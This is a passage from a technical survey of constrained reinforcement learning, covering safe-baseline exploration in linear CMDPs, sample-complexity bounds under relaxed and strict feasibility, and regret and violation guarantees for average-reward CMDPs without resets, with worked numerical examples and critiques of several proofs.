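| CV-OPS | Only that $\rho>0$ | $\sqrt K/\min(\rho,\rho^2)+1/\rho^4$ | 6,289 | Constant (strong) |

### Too many states to count

OptPess-LP and DOPE solve linear programs whose size grows with the number of states. In their 2025 paper on episode-wise safety, Kitamura and colleagues avoid this for linear CMDPs, in which $D$ known features of each state and action determine the rewards, utilities and transitions. An earlier method for this setting took on the order of $K^H$ computations, or $10^{60}$ for $K = 1{,}000$ episodes of $H = 20$ steps, and still violated the constraint.

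Before each episode, the agent looks for a multiplier $\lambda$ that gives a safe policy. For each $\lambda$ it tries, it works back from the last step and sets

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\kappa\big(Q_{r,h}+Q_{\text{bonus},h}+\lambda\,Q_{g,h}\big)(s,a)\Big),$$

where $Q_{r,h}$ is optimistic, $Q_{g,h}$ is pessimistic and $Q_{\text{bonus},h}$ is the extra reward for exploration. The constant $\kappa$ controls how much the policy randomises. If even the largest permitted $\lambda$ fails the pessimistic check, the agent plays the baseline. If $\lambda=0$ passes, it uses that policy. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between a value that fails and one that passes, then plays the policy for the passing value.

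This policy changes smoothly as $\lambda$ rises, whereas a greedy policy would jump from always fast to always careful. In the two-action example with $\kappa=0.1$, a pessimistic utility of 0.9 for careful and no exploration bonus, the agent searches for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.2. It rejects 0.6, accepts 0.9 and 0.75, and rejects 0.675. If it stops there, it uses 0.75 and plays careful with probability 0.68. The policy's pessimistic utility is then 0.61, just above the threshold.

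Kitamura and colleagues prove that the agent plays the baseline in at most of order $(D^3H^4/d^2)\log K$ episodes. Regret is of order $\sqrt{D^5H^8K}/d$, plus a term proportional to $1/d^2$. With $D=5$ features, $H=20$ steps and $d=1$, the leading term is about 8.9 million $\sqrt K$, and it falls below the trivial limit of $20K$ only after 200 billion episodes. The method also handles only one constraint.

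### How realistic is a known baseline?

Stradi and colleagues argue that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Li and colleagues give the example of a cautious rule-based driving controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits. Such policies are plausible when the constraint limits something the agent does, such as using power or spending money, but less obvious when it requires the agent to achieve something. An agent that must spend a third of its time watching each of two regions violates the constraint if it does nothing, and a transmitter that sends nothing saves power but has unlimited delays.

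The agent must also know how much slack the baseline has, which an engineer could estimate from past runs. By a standard bound for averages, 10,000 runs of 20 steps give a lower limit on the expected utility that is 0.3 below the observed average, with 99 per cent confidence. If the observed slack is 1, the agent can safely rely on only 0.7. MA-OPS accepts a limit of this kind in place of the exact value. Li and colleagues show that their agent can also estimate the slack on its own without violating the constraint. These estimates don't help if the environment has changed since the engineer collected the data, because the baseline may then be unsafe from the first episode.

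### "Every episode" still means on average

All these guarantees concern the expected utility of each episode's policy, not the outcome of a single run. With S-OPS and MA-OPS, the constraint holds for the mixture as a whole, but the agent draws one policy from it and follows that policy for the entire episode. If the candidate's true cost is 0.7, the agent has a 4/7 chance of following a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.3 on average, and the episode still counts as safe under the guarantee. The guarantee therefore offers no reassurance to an engineer who would not approve the candidate on its own.

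Other work constrains individual steps. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also covers limits on the expected cost at a given step, again without violations, but that expectation averages over the states the agent might be in. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the mean cost of each state and action the agent actually visits, so a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one. It allows some violation during exploration and bounds the total. Kitamura and colleagues consider step-wise limits too strict for some tasks. A drone can safely use a lot of energy briefly, as long as its battery lasts the flight.

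## How much more data a constraint requires

When only the returned policy matters, learning with a constraint requires the same order of episodes as learning without one under relaxed feasibility, which lets the policy miss the threshold by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, which allows no shortfall, the best known bound is larger by a factor of $H^2/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the Slater margin.

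### The benchmark without a constraint

With a reward alone, the agent needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Zhang and colleagues derive this upper bound from their optimistic algorithm's regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes. If the agent then picks one of its $K$ policies at random, its expected loss is the regret divided by $K$, or $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. This equals $\varepsilon$ when $K=SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. Earlier algorithms reached this rate only for small $\varepsilon$. The bound for UCBVI, for example, has an extra term of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$, which dominates when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/S$.

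Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) used a family of hard problems in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* to prove that no algorithm can do better in general. In these problems, the agent begins in a waiting state and decides when to leave it. It then moves through a tree of states to a leaf, where it takes an action. The action leads to either a good state, worth about $H$ in total, or a bad state, worth nothing. Each has probability one half, except that one combination of leaf, action and step makes the good state slightly more likely.

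There are on the order of $SAH$ combinations, and each episode tests only one. If the special combination raises the chance of the good state by $\varepsilon/H$, choosing it raises the policy's value by $\varepsilon$. Detecting a probability difference of $\varepsilon/H$ takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries, so testing every combination takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 500 combinations with 10,000 tries each, or 5 million episodes.

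One factor of $H$ in the lower bound comes from having to find the right step. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the bound falls to $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### The same problem with a constraint

Liu, Li and Yang prove that their algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes under relaxed feasibility, the same as without a constraint. Under strict feasibility it needs on the order of

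$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

The table uses the same example and ignores constants and logarithms. An error of 0.1 is 1 per cent of the largest possible total.

| Goal | Slater margin | Episodes | Time at 1,000 episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | – | 5 million | 1.4 hours |
| Relaxed feasibility | Any | 5 million | 1.4 hours |
| Strict feasibility | 5 | 20 million | 5.6 hours |
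| Strict feasibility | 1 | 500 million | 5.8 days |
| Strict feasibility | 0.1 | 50 billion | 1.6 years |

These figures are useful for comparing the goals but not for planning a training run, because the proofs also multiply the number of episodes by the fifth power of $\log(SAHK/\delta)$, a factor of about 9 million for $K=5$ million and $\delta=0.05$.

The agent returns a random mixture of the policies it computed during training, so even the strict guarantee holds only on average over the mixture. Learning a single accurate policy may take far more data. For example, the bound by Tran and colleagues is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$.

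### Two reward-only arguments that break down

The main difficulty in all these proofs is bounding the errors in the estimated transition probabilities, multiplied by the estimated values of the next states. The simplest way is to bound the error in each of the $S$ probabilities separately and multiply it by $H$, the largest possible value. OptPess-LP and DOPE, the two safe algorithms that plan with a linear program, use this kind of bound. In a reward-only problem, this approach gives regret of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$, which corresponds to 500 million episodes in the example instead of 5 million.

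Azar and colleagues avoid the loss by splitting the estimated value of the next state into its true value under the best policy, $V^*$, and the difference between the estimate and $V^*$. Because $V^*$ doesn't depend on the agent's data, the errors in the $S$ probabilities largely cancel in the first part, as they do in any average of independent observations. For the second part, the optimistic estimate is at least $V^*$ at every state and step, and $V^*$ is at least the true value of the agent's current policy. The difference is therefore no larger than the gap between the estimate and the current policy's true value at the next step, which the proof can bound in the same way.

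Under a constraint, $V^*$ may be lower than the current policy's value in some states. In the example with two roads, the best policy always drives carefully on the quiet road and earns 0.8 there, while a policy that always drives fast there earns 1. The fast policy either breaks the constraint or earns less overall, but the proof requires $V^*$ to be at least as high as the current policy's value on each road separately.

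Zhang and colleagues instead use the fact that backward induction computes the values at step $h+1$ only from the estimates for steps after $h$. Once the visit counts are fixed, these values are independent of the transition estimates for step $h$, so Zhang and colleagues can treat them as constants when bounding the errors at that step.

A constraint removes this independence too. Suppose the agent on the two roads must estimate the chance of getting the quiet one. If its estimate is 0.5, the best plan is to drive carefully on the busy road with probability 0.2, which gives that road a value of 0.88. If its estimate is 0.6, careful driving on the quiet road is enough to reach the threshold of 0.6, so the best plan is to always drive fast on the busy road, which raises that road's value to 1. The value at the second step therefore depends on the estimate for the first, and the errors at the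 two steps can reinforce each other.

### How the algorithm restores independence

Liu, Li and Yang use multipliers to remove the constraint from the backward pass. The agent builds an estimated CMDP from its data and runs many rounds of primal-dual updates on this estimate before acting. As in OptDual-CMDP, each round consists of a backward pass for the combined reward $\tilde r+\lambda\tilde g$ and an update of $\lambda$. The agent then follows a mixture of the resulting policies for one episode.

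With a fixed multiplier, the choice at each step no longer depends on estimates for earlier steps. For example, if $\lambda=0.5$, the agent drives carefully on the quiet road and fast on the busy one, whatever it estimates the chance of each road to be.

The multiplier $\lambda$ still depends on all the data, so the proof must hold for every value it might take. The agent rounds $\lambda$ to a grid so that there are finitely many values, and covering $N$ of them adds only a factor of about $\log N$ to the data needed. Leaving out constants, the grid in the example runs from 0 to 100 in steps of one millionth, so it has 100 million values, whose natural logarithm is about 18.

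The proof must also cover every possible history of visit counts. If the agent updated its estimates after each episode, the number of histories would grow exponentially with $K$. The agent therefore uses a rule from Zhang and colleagues and updates them only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step has doubled. Each of the 500 combinations then triggers at most about 22 updates in 5 million episodes. Each update uses only the observations since the previous one, which keeps the batches independent and still uses about half of the data.

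Finally, the exploration bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, plus a term of order $H/n$, whereas a simpler bonus would be $H/\sqrt n$. As in the analysis of DOPE+, using the variance reduces the number of episodes by a factor of $H$, from 50 million to 5 million in the example.

This last part leaves a gap in the proof. Zhang and colleagues designed their bonus so that raising the value of any next state never lowers the optimistic estimate. Because of this monotonicity, the best choice at a later step is also best for the steps before it. The monotonicity holds for the reward and the utility separately, but not for their weighted sum.

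Suppose $\lambda=0.65$ and the first step leads with equal probability to the two-action choice or to a state with a reward of 0 and a utility of 1. At the two-action choice, careful scores 1.05 and fast scores 1, so a backward pass picks careful. Suppose also that the bonus at the first step is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the next value, calculated separately for the reward and the utility. The total score is then 0.89 with careful and 0.99 with fast, because fast makes both values more variable. The highest-scoring policy therefore picks fast, so its choice at the second step again depends on the estimates for the first.

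Liu, Li and Yang treat the combined reward as fixed when they justify the backward pass, although the bonuses in it change with the policy. Their bound may well be correct, but this step needs a further argument.

The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. Under relaxed feasibility, the theorem requires about $H^4/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, or 100 million in the example. Repeating them after each of up to 11,000 updates would take about a trillion backward passes. Liu, Li and Yang report no experiments, so it is unknown whether far fewer rounds would be enough.

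### Why a strict constraint costs $1/\rho^2$

Under relaxed feasibility, the agent plans with a threshold of $b-\varepsilon/2$. The best constrained policy exceeds this threshold by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the optimal multiplier in the estimated problem is at most $2H/\varepsilon$. This holds even if the Slater margin $\rho$ is zero, so $\rho$ does not appear in the bound. The remaining $\varepsilon/2$ of allowed violation covers estimation and optimisation errors.

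Under strict feasibility, the agent has to raise the threshold to $b+\Delta$, so that a policy that looks good enough really does reach $b$. This costs some reward. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy with the highest utility, which exceeds $b$ by $\rho$. An agent that follows $\pi_g$ with probability $\Delta/\rho$ and the best constrained policy $\pi^*$ otherwise has an expected utility of at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\rho}\Big)b+\frac{\Delta}{\rho}(b+\rho)=b+\Delta .$$

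The mixture earns at most $H\Delta/\rho$ less than $\pi^*$. To keep this loss within half of the permitted error, the agent sets

$$\Delta=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

It must then learn the utility to within about $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\Delta$ in the benchmark gives

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2}=\frac{4SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=1$ in the example, $\Delta$ is 0.005, so the agent needs an estimate 20 times as precise. This requires 400 times as much data, or 100 times as much without the constant 4.

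The loss of $H\Delta/\rho$ is a worst case. For a small change in the threshold, the actual loss is about $\lambda^*\Delta$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. In the two-action example, with $\rho=0.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula sets $\Delta=0.02$. Raising the threshold by this much reduces the reward by only 0.012, although the formula allows for a loss of 0.05. If the agent knew that $\lambda^*=0.6$, it could raise the threshold by 0.083 and would need about a seventeenth of the data.

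### What "matching the lower bound" means

Liu, Li and Yang say that both of their bounds match known lower bounds. For relaxed feasibility, the lower bound by Darwiche Domingues and colleagues applies directly, because a reward-only problem is a CMDP in which every policy meets the constraint. The relaxed-feasibility bound and this lower bound both count episodes in the same kind of environment, and they differ only in constants and logarithms.

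The strict lower bound comes from a different setting. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study discounted problems with a simulator. The agent can ask the simulator for a next state from any state and action, without having to reach that state first, and each answer counts as one sample. They prove that strict feasibility requires at least on the order of

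$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\rho^2}$$

samples in the worst case, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and give an algorithm that needs no more than this, up to logarithms. Under relaxed feasibility, their algorithm needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, as in a reward-only problem.

Their proof uses $SA+1$ problems that are identical except for the result of one action in one state. The agent must check each action in each state, because any of them could be the one that differs. It also has to check very precisely. An error of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\rho$ in the estimated utility can make the best policy appear to break the constraint, and avoiding that policy can cost $\varepsilon$ in reward. Estimating a discounted value to within $x$ takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3x^2)$ samples in these problems. Substituting $x=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\rho$ and multiplying by $SA$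 gives the bound. (The same trade-off produces the term $\sqrt K/\rho$ in the lower bound on regret for agents that must be safe in every episode.)

Liu, Li and Yang extend the result to episodic problems in two steps. They first argue, correctly, that a simulator can generate whole episodes one transition at a time, so any agent that learns from episodes could run in the simulator and cannot beat the lower bound for learning with a simulator. They then replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$ and state a lower bound of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$, without proving it separately.

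The second step omits a unit conversion. Vaswani and colleagues count single transitions, and an episode contains $H$ of them. Direct substitution therefore gives only $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ episodes, or 50 million in the example with $\rho=1$, compared with an upper bound of 500 million.

The missing factor of $H$ probably belongs in the lower bound. Vaswani's hard problems have the same transition probabilities at every step, whereas Liu, Li and Yang let them change from step to step. Without a constraint, allowing this raises the lower bound from $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ to $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. One could perhaps prove the strict case by adding a waiting state to Vaswani's problems, so that the agent must also find the right step. Until someone does, the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ has much better support than the fifth power of $H$.

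Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm takes $\rho$ as an input, whereas Vaswani and colleagues show that about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\rho^2)$ extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. An agent without a simulator could probably estimate $\rho$ in a similar way by first treating the utility as its only reward. By the reward-only benchmark, this would take on the order of $SAH^3/\rho^2$ episodes, or 50,000 in the example, which is negligible compared with 500 million.

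In both the episodic and discounted settings, requiring strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by one over the square of the margin per step. This margin is $\rho/H$ for episodes and $(1-\gamma)\rho$ with discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives upper bounds for long-run averages with and without strict feasibility, and they differ by the same factor, where $\rho$ is already the margin per step.

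## Constraints on the long-run average without resets

A radio transmitter may run for months without returning to a starting state. The agent then has one long run instead of many episodes, and each decision affects the state it faces at the next one. Progress on this problem was slower than on the episodic version. It took until 2026 for an efficient algorithm to guarantee, with high probability, regret and constraint violation of order $\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps in environments that some policies never fully explore.

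### Averages over one endless run

The agent maximises the long-run average reward per step, $J_r^\pi$, while keeping the long-run average utility, $J_g^\pi$, at or above $b$. Both averages may depend on the starting state. The threshold $b$ and the Slater margin $\rho$ are now measured per step, so both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot moves between a charger and a workplace. At each step it can stay or move to the other place. A step at the workplace earns a reward of 1, and a step at the charger earns a utility of 1. The robot must spend at least half its time charging, so $b=0.5$, and the best average reward is also 0.5.

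A bound on discounted utility need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average, and here the best discounted policy breaks the long-run constraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts at the charger, leaves with probability 1/9 in each step and never returns has a weighted average utility of 0.5 and earns the highest discounted reward that the constraint allows. Yet its long-run average utility is zero, because it eventually works forever. A discount factor closer to 1 only postpones the problem. At 0.99, the robot can still meet the discounted constraint by leaving with probability 1/99 in each step and never returning.

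### Which environments an agent can learn

If a single wrong action could trap the agent permanently, no algorithm could guarantee a good long-run average, because the agent might have to take that action to discover that it is a trap. Theorists therefore restrict the environments they consider.

In an ergodic MDP, every policy keeps visiting every state, so the agent explores under any policy, and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The robot's problem is weakly communicating but not ergodic, because a robot that always stays never reaches the other place. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, describe weakly communicating MDPs as the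 largest class for which one can hope for guarantees in every instance.

### The span problem

In an episode of $H$ steps, a mistake about the next state can cost at most $H$. An endless run has no such limit, so the analysis needs another measure of how much the next state matters. This is the bias function $v_r^\pi$. It gives the total reward that a policy can expect from each state, over and above its long-run average, and satisfies

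$$J_r^\pi+v_r^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_r^\pi(s')\Big]$$

when the average is the same from every state. The span is the difference between its largest and smallest values.

Suppose the robot moves with probability $q$ in each step, wherever it is. For any $q$ above zero, it spends half its time in each place. With $q=0.01$, a robot that starts at the workplace stays there for 100 steps on average and earns 0.5 more than the long-run average per step, so the span is 50. With $q=0.5$, the span is 1.

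A large span magnifies the effect of errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Suppose that, unknown to the agent, one in 100 attempts to stay at the charger instead takes the robot to the workplace. The share of time spent charging then falls from 0.5 to about 0.498 with $q=0.5$, and to about a third with $q=0.01$.

When there is only a reward to maximise, the span is at most the diameter $D$, the largest average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. If prospects under the best policy were better in one state than in another by more than $D$, an agent in the worse state could gain by going straight to the better one, since it would lose at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. The policy could then not have been the best. For the robot, $D$ is 1, so the span is at most 1.

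This argument fails under a constraint. A robot at the charger would earn more by going straight to the workplace, but it would then charge too little. Every $q$ above zero gives the same average reward and utility, so the objective and constraints of a linear program do not distinguish a policy with a span of 1 from one with a span of 50 or 5,000.

### Early results and two disputed proofs

Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) report in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* that little was known before their work. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) gave an algorithm with regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and no constraint violation, but the agent had to know the transition probabilities and start with a safe policy that visits every state. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) dropped both requirements. Their optimistic algorithm extends UCRL and has regret and violation of order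 $T^{2/3}$, although its analysis relies on the exploration that occurs naturally in ergodic problems.

Two other papers, both by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), gave bounds of order $\sqrt T$: *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* and *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*. Chen and colleagues objected that both proofs were wrong about the span. The first took the diameter bound from the reward-only literature, where it applies to policies computed without constraints. The second stated that the span of any stationary policy is at most the diameter. The robot with $q=0.01$ is a counterexample, with a diameter of 1 and a span of 50.

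Later versions of both papers assume an ergodic problem and replace the diameter with $T_M$, the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. In *Regret Guarantees*, Agarwal and colleagues prove the new bound using the plausible transition model most favourable to the agent's policy. The true model is also plausible, and under it the policy gets from any state to any other within $T_M$ steps on average. If prospects in two states differed by more than $T_M$ under the favourable model, switching to the true model for the trip from the worse state to the better one would give a higher value, so the first model would not have been the most favourable. This repairs the step by using the policy's own travel time instead of that of the quickest route. The repair doesn't apply to the robot, because a policy of always staying never reaches another state, which makes $T_M$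 infinite.

### Posterior sampling

The algorithm in *Regret Guarantees*, CMDP-PSRL, explores by posterior sampling instead of optimism. The agent starts with a probability distribution over transition models and updates it as data arrive. It draws one model at random from this distribution, solves the planner's linear program as if that model were true, and follows the resulting policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Then it draws again. Rarely tried actions look good in some draws, which leads the agent to try them. With 10 states and 4 actions, the linear program has 40 variables, compared with 400 for the optimistic program of Singh and colleagues.

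If no policy meets the constraint in the sampled model, the agent ignores the constraint until it samples another model. The proof shows that this can happen only in phases shorter than $\sqrt T$ steps, and the number of phases grows logarithmically. Expected regret and constraint violation are both of order $T_MS\sqrt{AT}$, where the expectation also averages over the initial distribution of models.

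The theorem requires a Slater margin that is large compared with $T^{-1/4}$. With 10 states, 4 actions, $T_M=20$ and $\rho=0.4$, the stated condition holds only after about $6\times10^{18}$ steps. The algorithm worked in far fewer steps in a simulated queue with room for five customers, where the agent chose the service and arrival rates. Over 50 runs of 50,000 steps, its average reward approached the best possible value of 4.47 and its average violations approached zero. It clearly outperformed the algorithm of Singh and colleagues, though its results varied more between runs.

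In 2024, Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy extended posterior sampling to communicating problems, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy but not necessarily under every policy. Yu and colleagues report that this efficient algorithm also has regret and violation of order $\sqrt T$. Like the guarantee for CMDP-PSRL, this guarantee is an average over the initial distribution of models, so it need not hold in each environment.

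The concave-utility paper uses optimism and raises the threshold by a margin that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. The total violation stays bounded as $T$ grows. Agarwal and colleagues call this zero violation, but add that the agent may still violate the constraint early in learning.

### Constant violation in ergodic problems

Chen and colleagues' algorithm for ergodic problems follows one policy for a long block of steps, estimates from the block how good each action was, and then changes the policy slightly with a mirror-descent step, as in OptPrimalDual-CMDP. This approach avoids using the span of an estimated model.

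The estimate relies on the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process under the slowest-mixing policy. After each visit to a state within the block, the agent adds up the combined reward over the next $N=4t_{\text{mix}}\log_2T$ steps, then averages these sums to estimate the state's value. The starting state hardly matters after $N$ steps, so a longer window would not improve the estimate. The estimated values cannot exceed $N$ times the largest combined reward, however inaccurate the agent's transition model is. This bound also keeps the policy from changing abruptly, which the proof requires because each change disturbs the long-run behaviour.

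After each block, the multiplier rises or falls according to the average utility the agent received. The agent aims above the threshold by a margin of order $1/\sqrt T$ per step, which adds up to order $\sqrt T$ over the run and covers the errors. Regret is of order $\sqrt T$ and the total violation is constant.

With 10 states, 4 actions, $t_{\text{mix}}=10$, $\rho=0.4$ and at least a twentieth of the time spent in each state under any policy, the constant is about 150 billion, ignoring numerical factors and logarithms. Each step can fall short by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 150 billion steps. Each block would also be longer than a million steps. The agent must know the mixing time, how rarely a policy can visit a state, and the margin of some safe policy.

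Model-free methods have weaker bounds. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the best tabular method has regret of order $T^{5/6}$ in ergodic problems, and a policy-gradient method that also works with neural networks has regret and constraint violation of order $T^{4/5}$.

### Cutting the run into blocks

In a weakly communicating problem, the long-run behaviour of some policies depends on the starting state, so the windows of $N$ steps don't work. Chen and colleagues instead divide the run into $K$ blocks of $H$ steps and treat each block as an episode that starts in the state where the last one ended. Before each block, the agent solves an optimistic linear program like the one in OptCMDP.

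The best long-run policy may have a total utility below $Hb$ in a block that starts in an unfavourable state. The shortfall is at most the span of the policy's utility bias, $\text{sp}_g$, so the program requires a utility of only $Hb-\text{sp}_g$. For example, a robot that alternates between working and charging has a utility of 2 in a five-step block that starts at the workplace, although $Hb=2.5$.

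Short blocks repeat this allowance often, and it adds a total proportional to $K=T/H$ to the regret and violation. Errors in the transition model do more harm when blocks are long, because a wrong next state can affect all $H$ steps. These errors add up to order $H\sqrt K=\sqrt{HT}$. The two terms balance when $H$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives regret and violation of order $T^{2/3}$. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, a block is 14 steps long.

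The bound improves to order $\sqrt T$ if the program also limits the span of the values within each block to twice that of the best policy. The loss from an error about the next state is then at most a fixed amount instead of up to $H$, so the blocks can be longer. However, a state's value depends on ratios of the program's variables, so the extra constraints are not linear and the set of permitted solutions is generally not convex. No efficient way to solve the resulting problem is known, and in 2022 no practical algorithm achieved the better rate.

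### Strong duality without resets

A Lagrange multiplier would remove the constraint from each block's planning problem, but the usual proof of strong duality requires the occupancy measures of all policies to form a convex set. This set may not be convex for long-run averages in weakly communicating problems.

In the robot's problem, an occupancy measure gives the long-run share of time spent on each action in each place. The flow equations allow the robot to spend half its time staying at the charger and half staying at the workplace, without ever moving between them. No stationary policy can do this from a fixed start, because a robot that never moves spends all its time in one place. But a policy that moves the robot with probability 0.001 at each step comes very close to this split.

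Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that this holds in general. The flow equations define a shape with flat faces, and stationary policies can achieve every point in it except some boundary points that are not corners. Since policies can get arbitrarily close to those points, the best constrained reward equals the linear program's. For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is linear and reaches its maximum at a corner, which some policy achieves. Strong duality therefore carries over from the linear program to the problem over policies. Yu, Baek and Lee leave open whether strong duality also holds when the environment has several parts that the agent cannot travel between.

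Their algorithm, for linear CMDPs, divides the run into $K$ blocks of $H$ steps, updates a multiplier once per block and limits how far the estimated values can differ between states. Its regret and violation are of order $T^{2/3}$, down from $T^{3/4}$ for the efficient method of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023). The multiplier now prevents a better rate, because each block can change the total violation by up to $H$. The resulting loss is of order $H\sqrt K=\sqrt{HT}$, the same term that limited the rate of the linear program.

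### Making past violation part of the state

In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee removed this obstacle with the method introduced earlier as a running record of the constraint in the state. The record is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+b-g(s_t,a_t),\qquad z_1=0,$$

rounded to a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt T$. A positive $z$ is the total shortfall so far and a negative $z$ is a surplus. The agent maximises the altered reward

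$$\tilde r(s,z,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the next value of the record. The penalty $\Phi$ is a Huber potential, which is zero for a surplus, quadratic for a small shortfall and linear for a large one:

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0<z\le W\\[2pt] \Lambda\,(z-W/2) & z>W.\end{cases}$$

The agent sets $\Lambda=2/\rho$ and $W=\sqrt T$. An action loses reward if it increases the shortfall and gains reward if it reduces it. The slope of $\Phi$ acts as a multiplier, but the altered reward is a fixed function of the larger state. The agent has no additional transitions to learn, because it can calculate the next $z$.

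The slope never exceeds $\Lambda$, so the altered reward stays bounded however large the shortfall becomes. A penalty that was quadratic everywhere would make the reward unbounded, as does the infinite penalty in Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022).

**The two-action example.** Suppose the agent chooses between fast and careful 10,000 times. The threshold is 0.6 and $\rho=0.4$, so $\Lambda=5$, $W=100$ and the penalty is $0.025z^2$ for shortfalls up to 100. Playing fast instead of careful earns 0.6 more reward and leaves $z$ higher by 1. This is worthwhile until $z=12$, where the penalty's slope, $0.05z$, reaches 0.6.

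The agent plans in blocks of 100 steps and needs no random choices. Without exploration bonuses, it plays fast 52 times in the first block, which brings $z$ to 12, and 40 times in every later block, which keeps it there. After 10,000 steps the total violation is 12, and the agent has earned 7.2 more than the best constrained policy. In general the violation is $0.12\sqrt T$, since a larger $W$ makes the penalty rise more slowly.

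The algorithm divides the run into $\sqrt T$ blocks of $\sqrt T$ steps. Before each block, it does one pass of backward induction over every state, value of $z$ and step, using the observed transition frequencies and a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. For each $z$, it reduces any state's value that exceeds the lowest state's value by more than a constant $2C$. The agent then takes the best action at each step and carries both the state and $z$ over into the next block.

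Reducing the values does no harm because, for each $z$, the best constrained policy's values differ by at most $2C$ between states. Under that policy, the total utility over $H$ steps fluctuates by about $\sqrt H$. The penalty's curvature turns this fluctuation into a loss of order $\Lambda H/W$, which stays constant as $T$ grows because the width $W$ equals $H$.

Both bounds follow because all the penalties except the last cancel when the altered rewards are added up. The total is the ordinary reward collected over the run minus the final penalty, $\Phi(z_{T+1})$.

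The standard analysis of optimism shows that the agent loses at most order $\sqrt T$ in altered reward. Treating the run as blocks costs at most $C$ per block, which is again order $\sqrt T$ in total. So

$$\text{Regret}(T)+\Phi(z_{T+1})\le B,\qquad B\text{ of order }\sqrt T .$$

The penalty is never negative, so regret is at most $B$. To bound the violation, the proof must rule out a large negative regret, and for this it uses the strong duality result from May. Apart from terms of order $\sqrt T$, regret is at least $-\lambda^*z_{T+1}$, where $\lambda^*\le1/\rho$ is the optimal multiplier. For a positive $z$, the Huber penalty is at least $\Lambda z-\Lambda W/2$. Substituting both gives

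$$(\Lambda-\lambda^*)\,z_{T+1}\le B+\frac{\Lambda W}{2}+\text{order }\sqrt T .$$

Since $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ is at least $1/\rho$, the final shortfall is also of order $\sqrt T$.

### What the new method assumes and costs

The agent must know the number of steps, the Slater margin, and the spans of the reward and utility biases of the best policy. The reward and utility of every state-action pair must also be deterministic and known to the agent. The design depends on knowing the utility because the agent needs it to predict the next $z$.

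There must also be an optimal stationary policy that has the same averages from every starting state. Chen and colleagues take this from a textbook theorem, but Yu and colleagues point out that it can fail under a constraint and state it as an assumption. For example, it fails if the robot earns nothing in the step when it leaves the workplace. The robot then always does better by moving half as often, but if it never moves, it either never works or never charges. Its average reward can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reach it.

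The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. "Linear" means that known features describe the environment.

| Method | Environment | Regret | Violation | Regret term at $T=10^6$ | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Ergodic | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, policy updates | Ergodic | $\sqrt T$ | Constant | 1,000 | Yes |
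| Chen and colleagues, blocks | Weakly communicating | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, blocks with span limits | Weakly communicating | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Weakly communicating, linear | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 | Yes |
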